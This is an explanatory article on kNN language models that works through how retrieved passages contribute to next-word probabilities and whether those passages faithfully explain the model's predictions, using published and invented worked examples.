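# Do retrieved contexts explain the predictions of nearest-neighbor language models?

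## How a nearest-neighbor language model predicts the next word

To predict the next word of a text, a nearest-neighbor language model searches a stored collection for passages that resemble the text so far, retrieves the word that followed each one, and mixes those words into its own prediction. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, the kNN-LM, where k is the number of passages the search returns, NN stands for nearest neighbors and LM for language model. A kNN-LM can display these k passages beside every word it predicts. Ordinary language models have no comparable record, because what they learned from their training text is stored in millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read off which documents lie behind a given word. Whether the retrieved passages explain a kNN-LM's prediction is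 harder to establish, and depends on how they enter the calculation.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook, illustrates this with a model that is given the phrase "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. The probabilities of the possible continuations form a next-token distribution. Tokens are the units that models work with, and in English they are mostly whole words but can be parts of words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

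The network converts the context, meaning all the tokens so far, into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, and computes the next-word probabilities from that vector. Khandelwal and colleagues hypothesized that converting the context into a vector is easier than predicting the next word from it. They point out that any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for nearly the same continuations, even without knowing what Dickens wrote. If a model gives the two contexts similar vectors, a stored sentence that contains one of them can supply the missing title for the other.

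Researchers compare language models by their perplexity on held-out text, which is text that the model did not see in training. For each of the N tokens in that text they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, average the logarithms, and undo the logarithm at the end:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token | its context) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four options. Lower perplexity is better. It depends only on the probability the model gives each correct token, so two models can reach the same perplexity in different ways.

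### Building the datastore

A kNN-LM starts with an ordinary trained language model, called the base model, and leaves its parameters unchanged. Khandelwal and colleagues used a transformer (the standard neural network design for language) with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a benchmark of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. They then ran the trained model once over a corpus and saved a key-value pair at every position to form the datastore. The key is the vector the model computes for the preceding context, and the value is the token that came next. In the main experiment the corpus was the training text itself, so the datastore had 103 million entries and contained no new text. Later experiments examined why such a datastore would help.

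A transformer computes several vectors for each position, and a kNN-LM's performance depends on which one is used as the key. Each layer has a self-attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the result at a single position. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six vectors from the last layer as keys. The best was the vector of 1,024 numbers that enters the last feed-forward network, after a rescaling step called layer normalization. It lowered the perplexity on the validation text, a held-out portion for tuning, from 17.96 to 16.06, while the final output vector lowered it only to 17.07. They suggest that self-attention contributes more to representing the input, while the feed-forward network contributes more to the prediction. Two passages are therefore "similar" in a kNN-LM if their vectors are close at the chosen point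 in that network, and choosing a different point gives different neighbors.

Each datastore entry contains only a vector and a token. To print a neighbor, a program has to copy some of the text before that token from the corpus, and the programmer decides how much. The vector itself depends on much more text. When Khandelwal and colleagues computed the key vectors for WikiText-103, at least 1,536 tokens of earlier text were available at each position, which is several pages, but the examples they print range from a single sentence to a short paragraph.

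### From neighbors to a probability

To continue a text, the kNN-LM first runs it through the base model, which produces a next-token distribution, p_LM, and a vector for the current context, called the query. The query is taken from the same point in the network as the keys. The kNN-LM then searches for the k keys closest to the query, with k = 1,024 in the original setup. It measures closeness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' corresponding numbers.

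Comparing the query with all 103 million keys for every token would be slow, so Khandelwal and colleagues used FAISS, an open-source library for searching large sets of vectors. They grouped the keys into 4,096 clusters in advance and searched only the 32 clusters nearest to each query. If the clusters were all the same size, each search would cover about 800,000 keys, less than one percent of the datastore. The search misses any close keys in other clusters, so the "nearest neighbors" are the nearest found among the keys searched.

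Next the distances become weights. A neighbor at distance d gets exp(−d), and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one, an operation known as a softmax. Many neighbors will have the same token as their value, and the model adds their weights together:

p_kNN(y | x) = (sum of exp(−d) over neighbors whose value is y) ÷ (sum of exp(−d) over all k neighbors)

Here x is the current context and y is a candidate for the next token. The result, p_kNN, is the retrieval distribution. For example, suppose the text is again "so long and thanks for" and the search returns the three neighbors below (the distances are invented).

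| Distance | Token that followed | exp(−d) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| 2 | the | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| 3 | all | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The retrieval distribution gives *all* 0.755, *the* 0.245, and every other token zero. Those zeros are a serious defect. Even with 1,024 neighbors, at most 1,024 of the roughly 250,000 words in the WikiText-103 vocabulary can receive any probability, and a single correct word outside that set would make the perplexity of the retrieval distribution infinite. The last step repairs this by mixing in the base model:

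p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

The retrieval weight λ is a number between 0 and 1. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned it on validation text and found 0.25 best for WikiText-103, so the base model contributes three quarters of the final probability. With that value, and the textbook's probabilities for p_LM, *all* rises from 0.44 to 0.52 and *the* falls from 0.33 to 0.31. *Your* still has a probability of 0.11, although no neighbor contains it.

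*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) applies λ to the base model instead of the neighbors, so its 0.75 would be Khandelwal's 0.25. Many implementations also divide each distance by a number called the temperature before taking the exponential, as *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) does in its formula. The 2019 equation has no such term, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. In the toy case, a temperature of 10 would change the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The three retrieved passages would be the same, but their weights would be nearly equal. How much each neighbor seems to contribute to a prediction therefore depends partly on a setting tuned for perplexity.

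### The original result

On the WikiText-103 test set, adding the datastore lowered the base model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without changing any parameters. This was the best published result at the time for models trained on that data alone. The drop in perplexity means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 5.4 percent to 6.2 percent. Retrieving more neighbors steadily improved the results up to 1,024, the largest number tried, though eight were enough to beat the previous record. The same method lowered perplexity on a corpus of books from 11.89 to 10.89, so the effect was not limited to encyclopedia articles.

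Nearest-neighbor language models had forerunners in cache models, which raise the probability of words that have occurred recently. Kuhn proposed cache models in 1988. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) introduced a neural version that stores each recent context vector with the word that followed it. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the store to all the vectors seen so far and searched it with approximate nearest-neighbor methods. Khandelwal and colleagues filled their store from the training corpus instead of the text being read. Adding a cache of the text being read lowered test perplexity slightly further, to 15.79.

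Because the datastore is separate from the base model, it can also hold text that the model never trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion. It reached a lower perplexity (13.73) than a model of the same design trained on all 3 billion (15.17). In another test, adding a datastore of books to a model trained only on Wikipedia reduced its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47. The best retrieval weight for this change of domain was 0.65, compared with 0.25 in the main experiment. So no single figure describes how much of a kNN-LM's prediction comes from retrieval, even before considering differences between tokens.

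The method needs a lot of storage, and it takes time because the search has to run again for every token. At four bytes per number, 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers take up about 420 gigabytes, even though the corpus is tiny by present standards. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes for the search, or under 7 gigabytes in all. But validation perplexity rose from 16.06 to 16.5 when they also used the compressed keys to compute the distances for the softmax.

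### Retrieval through the input

Unlike nearest-neighbor language models, most retrieval systems today find relevant documents and put their text into the model's input, before the question or the passage to be continued. This approach is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, which Jurafsky and Martin define as retrieving documents likely to help with a question and having a language model generate the answer from them.

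Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested a simple version of this on next-token prediction, so it is easy to compare with the kNN-LM. Every four tokens, they used the last 32 tokens of the text as a search query, found the best match among 100-word passages of Wikipedia with BM25 (a classic formula that scores shared words), and placed that passage in front of the text. They did not change the model. On WikiText-103, retrieval lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model from 37.5 to 29.6, and that of the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 20.0 to 16.6. The paper also provides a later comparison for the 2019 results. LLaMA-33B, a much larger model from 2023, scored 6.3 on the same test set without retrieval, although its training data included Wikipedia.

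The retrieved passage plays a different part in the two methods. In-context retrieval has no p_kNN and no λ. Its prediction is

p(y | x) = p_LM(y | passage, x)

and whatever the passage does to the probabilities, it does inside the network, where the passage's tokens mix with all the others. The model may copy from the passage, draw loosely on it or ignore it, and the formula looks the same in each case. Min and colleagues describe the difference as one between direct influence on the output distribution, in a kNN-LM, and indirect influence through the input. For someone who wants to know what a passage contributed, this is a large practical difference. In a kNN-LM each neighbor is a separate term in a sum, and one can strike it out with a pocket calculator. With in-context retrieval one has to run the model again without the passage and compare.

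Min and colleagues also compared how well the two methods predict. Their base model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and conversation. They tested it on eight kinds of text that it had mostly not been trained on, such as news, e-mail and clinical notes, with a datastore for each. The base model alone averaged a perplexity of 19.0. In-context retrieval lowered this to 16.9, and the kNN-LM lowered it to 12.0. This is not a strong test of in-context retrieval, because a model of this size had no training in using retrieved text, and current models use such text far better. Still, poor prediction evidently did not hold the kNN-LM back.

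The main obstacles to adopting the kNN-LM were engineering ones. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, observe that methods that work on the output need a much larger index because they store a vector for every token, while other methods store one per chunk of text. They place most widely adopted systems in the group that works on the input. Input methods still dominated in November 2026, when Tang, Li and colleagues, in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, called putting passages in the prompt "the default". They list the kNN-LM among the options for combining evidence with a model's output probabilities, and note that these options require access to the model's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. In-context retrieval needs only a model that accepts a longer prompt.

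Token-level retrieval is now used mainly as a research tool. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* adds datastores to GPT-2 models to test whether stored examples improve their handling of grammar in sentences with rare words. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses token-level retrieval to detect machine-written text. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a small network to imitate the retrieval distribution, which removes the need for a datastore or search but also leaves no retrieved neighbors to show. The original kNN-LM remains the most favorable case for explanation because every step from the passages to the retrieval distribution is known arithmetic.

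### Faithful or only plausible

Whether the list of neighbors explains a prediction depends on more than the model having used them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a system might have an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, trained on justifications written by people. Its text will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst combination when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation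 for the model's actual grounds.

They therefore argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness. People who find an explanation sensible are judging its plausibility; if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. This matters for nearest-neighbor models because a list of retrieved passages can easily seem sensible. The passages were written by people, often on the same subject as the text being continued, and at least some of them end in the predicted word.

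Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg review one family of these tests, called erasure, which removes what an explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the decision changes, or removes what it ranks lowest and checks whether the decision stays the same. They do not endorse every assumption behind such tests, in particular that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Once the search has returned its neighbors, that assumption holds exactly for the numerator of the retrieval distribution, which is a sum, but not for the network that computed the keys and the query.

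Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. The kNN-LM is fairly similar, since it also uses a softmax to assign weights to pieces of text, and a reader takes the heavily weighted ones as the reasons for the prediction. The case for the kNN-LM is stronger because its weights go straight into the output probability with no further layers in between, but this argument covers only one step of the computation.

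They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the model, the task and even the individual input, because every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees for a newer kind of explanation, which describes a network's internal states in words. There is no settled way to measure the degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

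In the kNN-LM, the list of neighbors is a nearly ideal explanation of p_kNN, because anyone can recompute that distribution exactly from the neighbors, their distances and the temperature. But the final prediction also depends on p_LM, which had three times the weight of p_kNN in the original setup. The list also doesn't explain why these keys were near the query, since the distances come from the same opaque network that the list was meant to make readable.

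A reader who sees a passage printed beside a predicted word may conclude that the passage raised the word's probability, that it recognizably resembles the text, that looking up such passages is what makes the model better, that no other text played a part, or that the passage is evidence for what the model wrote. Some of these conclusions can be true while others are false. For example, a passage about the wrong person can raise the probability of the right date, and a passage that clearly supports a sentence can contribute almost nothing to producing it. Only the conclusion about probability can be checked from the formula alone.

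## How much each retrieved context contributes to a prediction

In a kNN-LM, the final probability of a word is the sum of a term from the base model and a term from each retrieved context that was followed by that word. Dividing a context's term by the total gives its contribution share, the fraction of the probability that came from that context. This share is exact, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would have been different without the context.

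### The contribution formula

Let w_i be the weight of neighbor i after the softmax, and v_i the token stored with it. The mixture from the previous section then becomes

p(y) = λ · Σ w_i · 1[v_i = y] + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

where 1[v_i = y] equals 1 if the neighbor's token is y and 0 if it is not. The contribution share of neighbor i to token y is its own term divided by the whole:

share of neighbor i = λ · w_i · 1[v_i = y] ÷ p(y)

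Adding up all the neighbors' shares gives retrieval's total share, λ · p_kNN(y) ÷ p(y). The rest, (1 − λ) · p_LM(y) ÷ p(y), is the base model's share.

In the earlier example, "so long and thanks for", the mixture gave *all* a probability of 0.52. The neighbor at distance 1 contributed 32 percent of that probability, the other neighbor that ended in *all* contributed 4 percent, the base model contributed 64 percent, and the neighbor that ended in *the* contributed nothing.

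This arithmetic is exact, like that of the retrieval distribution, and the only additional inputs are λ and a single number from the base model. Few other models allow such a calculation. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that comes fairly close. It predicts from a small number of learned vectors called prototypes, and training ties each prototype to a cluster of similar positions in the training text. But the prototypes' contributions add up in the logits, before the softmax. Adding a fixed amount to a word's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, and the resulting change in probability depends on the scores of all the other words. In a kNN-LM the contributions add up after the softmax, so a statement such as "this passage supplied a third of the probability" has a definite meaning.

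The model that Ley and colleagues built has an explicit residual, the part of the network's internal state that the prototypes fail to reproduce. When the residual dominates, the prototypes explain little of the prediction. In a kNN-LM, the retrieved passages likewise explain little when the base model's share dominates. The formula measures how large this share is but not where it came from. If the datastore holds the base model's own training text, as it did in the main 2019 experiment, a passage may also have shaped p_LM during training, and its contribution share leaves out that influence.

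To interpret a share, we also need a baseline, and the natural one is λ. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that retrieval raises a token's probability only if p_kNN exceeds p_LM, whatever the value of λ. Retrieval therefore raises a token's probability exactly when its total share is greater than λ. In the example above, retrieval supplied 20 percent of the final probability of *the*, but λ was 25 percent, so the probability of *the* fell slightly.

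Retrieval often gives a token a lower probability than the base model does. Nishida and colleagues added a datastore to GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and tested it on a version of WikiText-103 that they had re-split to put more rare words in the test text. On average, tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore had a lower probability under retrieval than under the base model. *FreeBSD*, which occurred six times, averaged 0.029 under retrieval and 0.320 under the base model. With a retrieval weight λ of 0.25, the neighbors supplied 3 percent of its average final probability, which was 0.25, down from the base model's 0.32. *Song*, which occurred 67,141 times, averaged 0.525 under retrieval and 0.421 under the base model, so the neighbors supplied 29 percent of its final probability and raised it from 0.42 to 0.45.

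If no neighbor has the right token, every neighbor's share is zero and the final probability is three quarters of the base model's probability. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences in the datastore, this happened more than half the time even with 1,024 neighbors. In one passage where the next word was *FreeBSD*, the three nearest neighbors ended in *the*, *Perl* and *a*. A program could still show these passages beside the word, although their only effect would have been to make it less likely.

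### The published examples

Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) printed five examples from WikiText-103, each with the correct next word, its probability under retrieval and under the base model, and three or four retrieved passages with their weights. They did not print the mixture or the shares, but both follow from the formula with λ = 0.25.

| Correct token | p_kNN | p_LM | Mixture | Share of all neighbors | Share of the top neighbor |
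|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.343 | 73% | 73% |
| honour | 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 93% | 93% |
| 1998 | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.617 | 39% | 38% |
| Carmen | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 55% | 32% |
| develops | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 60% | 60% |

The first row comes from an article about a New Zealand rugby team of 1888–89, at the words "a significant impact on the". The top neighbor, a sentence about team captain Joseph Warbrick's "lasting impact on the" development of the game, has nearly all the retrieval weight. A passage about a rugby club's impact on its district has a weight of 0.00012. In this example, the top neighbor accounts for almost three quarters of the final probability, and the base model accounts for the rest.

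The evidence for *Carmen* is more mixed. The text describes a singer's first operatic performance, in "Bizet's". The top neighbor, a passage about Gustav Mahler adding operas to a theater's repertoire, supplies 32 percent of the final probability. Another printed passage ending in *Carmen* supplies 6 percent. A third ends in *opera* and supplies nothing, although it has more weight than the second. Together, the printed passages account for 0.425 of the 0.624 probability that retrieval gives to *Carmen*. The remaining 0.199, or 18 percent of the final probability, came from neighbors that the table leaves out.

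In the last row, from a description of a mushroom, retrieval supplied 60 percent of the probability of *develops* after "In age, it", but that probability was only 1.3 percent. Passages ending in *generally* and *has* had weights of 0.029 and 0.028, close to the 0.031 of the passage ending in the correct word. If the base model gave *has* a probability above 0.8 percent, which is low for such a common verb, *has* ranked above *develops*.

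None of these tables can show that retrieval was decisive, meaning that it changed which word came first, because they give the base model's probability only for the correct word. For example, the base model gave *development* a probability of 0.124. Retrieval moved it into first place only if the strongest competitor had a probability between 0.124 and about 0.46. If the competitor had less, *development* was already first and retrieval only made it more probable. If the competitor had more, it stayed ahead even after retrieval. The answer is certain in one row, where the base model gave *1998* a probability of 0.503. No other token could match that, so retrieval was not decisive there despite its 39 percent share.

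The tables also don't show how much retrieval usually contributes. Khandelwal and colleagues say they looked at cases where p_kNN was significantly better than p_LM, and any such case must have a retrieval share above 25 percent. The printed passages are a selection too. For *1998*, the lightest printed passage has a weight of 0.00000048. If it were the fourth heaviest of the 1,024 neighbors, the remaining 1,020 could add up to at most 0.0005. But the four printed weights sum to only 0.945, so the others add up to about 0.055, and some of them must outweigh passages in the table.

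### Share, removal and decisiveness

An invented example helps separate these ideas. Suppose a model is predicting the name of a city, and the base model assigns probability 0.40 to *London*, 0.30 to *Paris* and 0.30 to other words. The search returns five neighbors, λ is 0.25 and the temperature is 1.

| Distance | Token | Weight | Share of the final probability of *Paris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 0.404 | 24% |
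| 1.5 | Paris | 0.245 | 14% |
| 2 | London | 0.148 | none |
| 2 | Paris | 0.148 | 9% |
| 3 | Rome | 0.055 | none |

The retrieval distribution gives *Paris* 0.797 and *London* 0.148. After mixing with the base model's distribution, *Paris* has 0.424 and *London* 0.337. The neighbors together change the top prediction from *London* to *Paris*, even though the base model supplies 53 percent of the final probability of *Paris*.

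One might expect that removing the neighbor at distance 1, with its 24 percent share, would lower the probability of *Paris* by 24 percent. It lowers it by 8 percent, from 0.424 to 0.390. The weights have to add up to one, so when a neighbor leaves, its weight passes to the others in proportion to what they already have, and most of it goes to the two remaining *Paris* neighbors. In general, if a neighbor has weight w and retrieval gives its token a total of P, removing it lowers the token's final probability by

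λ · w · (1 − P) ÷ (1 − w)

If no other neighbor has the same token, then P equals w and the loss is λ · w, the neighbor's entire contribution, so the share and the effect of removal are the same. The effect shrinks as more of the other neighbors have that token, but the share does not depend on which tokens they have. For the Mahler passage in the *Carmen* example, the share is 32 percent and the loss on removal would be 18 percent.

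Passages with no share in the prediction can still affect it. Removing the *London* neighbor raises the probability of *Paris* from 0.424 to 0.459, because most of the *London* neighbor's weight moves to *Paris*. Removing the closest *Paris* neighbor has about as large an effect in the opposite direction.

Whether *Paris* stays in first place is a separate matter again.

| Neighbors removed | *Paris* | *London* | First place |
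|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.424 | 0.337 | Paris |
| Paris at 1 | 0.390 | 0.362 | Paris |
| Paris at 1.5 | 0.408 | 0.349 | Paris |
| Paris at 1 and at 1.5 | 0.331 | 0.406 | London |
| Paris at 1 and at 2 | 0.362 | 0.383 | London |
| all five, using the base model alone | 0.300 | 0.400 | London |

*London* leads by 0.10 in the base model, which has three times the weight of retrieval, so the prediction in the table is *Paris* only when *Paris* leads by more than 0.30 in the retrieval distribution. With all the neighbors included, its lead is 0.65. Removing the closest neighbor cuts the lead to 0.41, which is still enough, and removing the two closest cuts it to zero. Removing any one neighbor leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing either of two pairs changes it, and both pairs include the closest neighbor.

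These figures are calculated as if the list got shorter, but a real search would refill it. If someone deleted the closest *Paris* entry from the datastore, the sixth-nearest entry would move into the top five. Suppose that entry lay at distance 3 and ended in *London*. Then *London* would win by 0.378 to 0.376, so deleting one entry would change the prediction after all. With 1,024 neighbors and a temperature of 1, the added entry usually has too little weight to matter much. Refilling the list matters more when k is small or the temperature is high, or when someone deletes a whole source and many entries change at once.

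In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied the same idea in text classifiers that do not retrieve. They looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a classifier's decision. There are far too many sets to retrain the classifier without each one, so they used an approximation to find candidates and then checked those by retraining. They found a set for nearly 80 percent of the movie reviews they tested, but for only about a tenth of the student essays. In one case, the classifier judged a favorable review to be negative, but would have judged it positive if a single unfavorable review that also mentioned sex and drugs had been left out of training. The connection between the two reviews was superficial, and Yang and colleagues suggest that such findings give people grounds to contest an automated decision.

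They also found that the number of examples needed to flip a decision was related to the classifier's confidence, but that many confident decisions depended on a small set. They warn that several different sets may each be enough to flip the same decision, as the two pairs do in the *Paris* example. In that case, anyone who reports one set as "the" decisive passages has chosen it from several. The test needs no retraining or approximation, at least for the datastore of a kNN-LM.

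### When the neighbors agree

The formula for the effect of removal gives zero for every neighbor when they all have the same token, because P then equals 1. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020), which applied the method to translation, gives a real example. The model was translating a German sentence about Papua and had produced "But not much has". All eight neighbors ended in *changed*. The four that the paper prints had weights of 0.143, 0.137, 0.130 and 0.121, which are also their shares because this demonstration used retrieval alone (λ = 1). Retrieval gave *changed* a probability of 1, and would still do so if any seven of the eight passages were removed.

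The eight passages agreed, and any one of them would have been enough for the prediction. Removing one passage at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered, although together they were the entire basis of the prediction. The shares, about an eighth for each passage, give a better picture, but a reader could wrongly infer from them that the translation needed all eight.

In another example from the translation paper, the neighbors disagree. After the single word "We", retrieval gave *will* 0.639, *are* 0.238 and *intend* 0.123. The heaviest passage ending in *will* had a weight of 0.145, almost the same as the heaviest passage for *changed*. Removing it would lower *will* from 0.639 to 0.578. Passages with nearly equal weights can therefore have quite different effects, depending on what the other neighbors contain, and a reader who sees only a passage and its weight can't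 tell how large its effect is.

Khandelwal and colleagues rightly call the translation model interpretable because people can directly inspect the data behind its predictions. But inspecting the passages one by one does not reveal redundancy, which depends on the whole set. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) note in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* that many retrieved neighbors share the same target token, so redundancy seems common. The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit among overlapping passages. It averages a passage's effect over all the combinations of other passages it could join. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes such values with a datastore like that of a kNN-LM.

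### One neighbor or hundreds

Whether an honest citation would name one passage or hundreds depends largely on three settings: the temperature, the number of neighbors k, and λ.

Temperature most directly affects how much each neighbor contributes. Two neighbors whose distances differ by g have weights in the ratio exp(g ÷ temperature). In the *development* example, the top passage outweighs the one about the rugby club's district by about 8,300 to 1, which implies a difference in distance of about 9. At a temperature of 10, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1. Nishida and colleagues note that as the temperature rises without limit, distance stops mattering and a token's retrieval probability becomes the fraction of neighbors that have it. If 600 of 1,024 neighbors then ended in the predicted word, each would contribute 1/600 of retrieval's part, and it would take 540 passages to account for 90 percent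 of that part.

The original kNN-LM used a temperature of 1, which Xu and colleagues found was close to the best value. Later systems often use higher temperatures. The translation experiments worked best at 10 or 100; according to the paper, a low temperature lets a single neighbor receive most of the probability. Nishida and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1,000 and settled on 10, with 1,024 neighbors. Distances differ in scale between base models, so a temperature of 10 flattens the weights more for some models than for others. Still, the 2019 examples in which one passage has 99.8 percent of the weight come from a setting that favors such concentration. *kNN-Adapter* (2023) includes a version that learns a separate temperature for each neighbor, so a closer passage can end up with less weight than a more distant one.

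Spreading the weight more evenly can reduce a neighbor's share while making that neighbor more important to the outcome. At a temperature of 10, the closest neighbor's share in the *Paris* example falls from 24 percent to 14, and *Paris* still wins, by 0.381 to 0.349. But its lead in the retrieval distribution is down to 0.43, not far above the 0.30 it needs, and removing any one of the three *Paris* neighbors would now make *London* the top prediction. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), which built retrieval distributions from 207 billion stored token vectors, describes p_kNN as a weighted vote over the retrieved next tokens, and as in an election, a vote that is a small part of the total can decide the result when it is close.

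The number of neighbors, k, sets an upper limit on how many passages could need citing. In the *Paris* example, the closest neighbor would supply 53 percent of the final probability with k = 1, while the same passage supplies 24 percent with k = 5. A larger k makes the right token more likely to appear among the neighbors, but Nishida and colleagues point out that it also brings in more neighbors with other tokens, which dilute the right one.

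The best number of neighbors depends on the task. On WikiText-103, perplexity kept improving up to 1,024 neighbors, so the distant ones were useful as a group, even though hardly any of them could have mattered alone. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* found a different pattern when it tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. It kept λ at 0.25 and compared 1, 16 and 1,024 neighbors. For sentences with rare words, 16 neighbors did best in all six combinations of model and grammatical construction. The paper attributes the improvement over a single neighbor to pooling evidence from several examples, and the decline at 1,024 probably to noise from less relevant ones. In both experiments, the search found useful information beyond the single closest passage.

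Showing only the first few passages can therefore leave out much of what contributes to a prediction. In the *Carmen* example, the neighbors missing from the table contribute three times as much to the final probability as the second *Carmen* passage in the table. The problem is worse when the weights are more even. Suppose the closest of 1,000 neighbors has a weight of 0.10 and ends in *London*, while 700 of the others have weights of 0.0009 each and end in *Paris*. Retrieval then gives *Paris* a probability of 0.63 and *London* at most 0.37, but the top passage supports *London*, and no single *Paris* passage has enough weight to seem worth mentioning.

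Finally, λ limits the combined effect of all the neighbors. Retrieval can add at most λ to the probability of any token, and it can overturn the base model's first choice only if that choice leads the eventual winner by less than λ ÷ (1 − λ) in the base model's probabilities. At λ = 0.25, retrieval cannot overturn a lead of more than one third, whatever the datastore contains. At 0.65, the best value for domain adaptation in the 2019 experiments, it can overturn any lead, even when the base model gives its first choice a probability of 1. The translation experiments used values from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the languages and the subject matter.

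With stronger base models, the tuned values of λ have been low. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024, *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*) added datastores to models with seven to eight billion parameters. For Llama 2 with a datastore of encyclopedia, news and review text, the best settings were a λ of 0.2, a temperature of 5 and 2,048 neighbors. For Mistral 7B with the same kind of datastore, they were 0.1, 10 and 2,048. In the Mistral system, retrieval could change the base model's top choice only where that choice led by less than one ninth in probability, and the average neighbor added at most 0.00005 to a token's probability. Geng and colleagues found that these settings barely changed the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 36.3 percent without retrieval and 36.5 or 36.6 percent with it, depending on the datastore. The base model alone would probably have chosen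 most of the words in those answers, even though a program could display 2,048 retrieved passages beside each one.

The accuracy of the distance calculation can change the tuned value of λ, and therefore retrieval's share of a prediction. Xu and colleagues tuned λ twice for the same search results. The best value was 0.271 with the approximate distances that the search software returns and 0.176 with recomputed exact distances. When retrieval and the base model give a token equal probability, retrieval's share equals λ, so it would be 27 percent with the approximate distances and 18 percent with the exact ones. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) replaces the fixed λ with one that depends on how similar the retrieved text is to the text being continued.

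## What retrieved contexts have in common with the text being continued

A kNN-LM retrieves the stored contexts whose vectors are closest to the query. Two vectors can be close because the contexts are similar in wording, in meaning, or in what is likely to come next. Suppose the text so far is "Dickens wrote". The stored context "Few critics liked what Dickens wrote" repeats both words, but probably continues with a full stop or a preposition. "*Oliver Twist* is a novel by" is about the same fact, but the author's name should come next. "Last night the cinema showed" shares neither words nor subject with "Dickens wrote", but a title should come next in both.

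Readers can easily see when two contexts share wording, and they can judge whether the contexts share meaning. It is harder to recognize that two contexts create similar expectations about the next word. The cinema passage might supply exactly the right word and still look like a mistake to a reader who sees it listed as evidence.

### Why next-word training favors shared expectation

In its last step, a language model turns the context vector into a score for every word, so two contexts with the same final vector get the same prediction. Training rewards good predictions, and one way to make them is to give similar vectors to contexts with similar continuations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, derive a strong version of this for an idealized model. For each context, they consider the set of words that ever follow it in the training text.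 If two contexts have the same set, training turns their vectors h and h′ toward the same direction:

same set of next words ⇒ cos(h, h′) → 1

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The vectors of two contexts can converge in direction even if their next words have different frequencies. For example, if *tea* follows one context 90% of the time and *coffee* 10%, and the proportions are reversed for the other context, the two vectors still converge in direction. This happens because the part of the scores that separates possible words from impossible ones keeps growing during training, while the part that depends on the frequencies stays bounded.

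This result assumes vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, a network flexible enough to give any context any vector, and training that continues to the lowest possible loss. Zhao and colleagues checked it on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, and on a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 short stories. In both, contexts with the same next words had closely aligned vectors. The WikiText-103 model is far from meeting these conditions, since its vectors have 1,024 numbers and its vocabulary has roughly 250,000 words. For a model like that, the theory predicts the direction in which training moves the vectors, but not how far they move.

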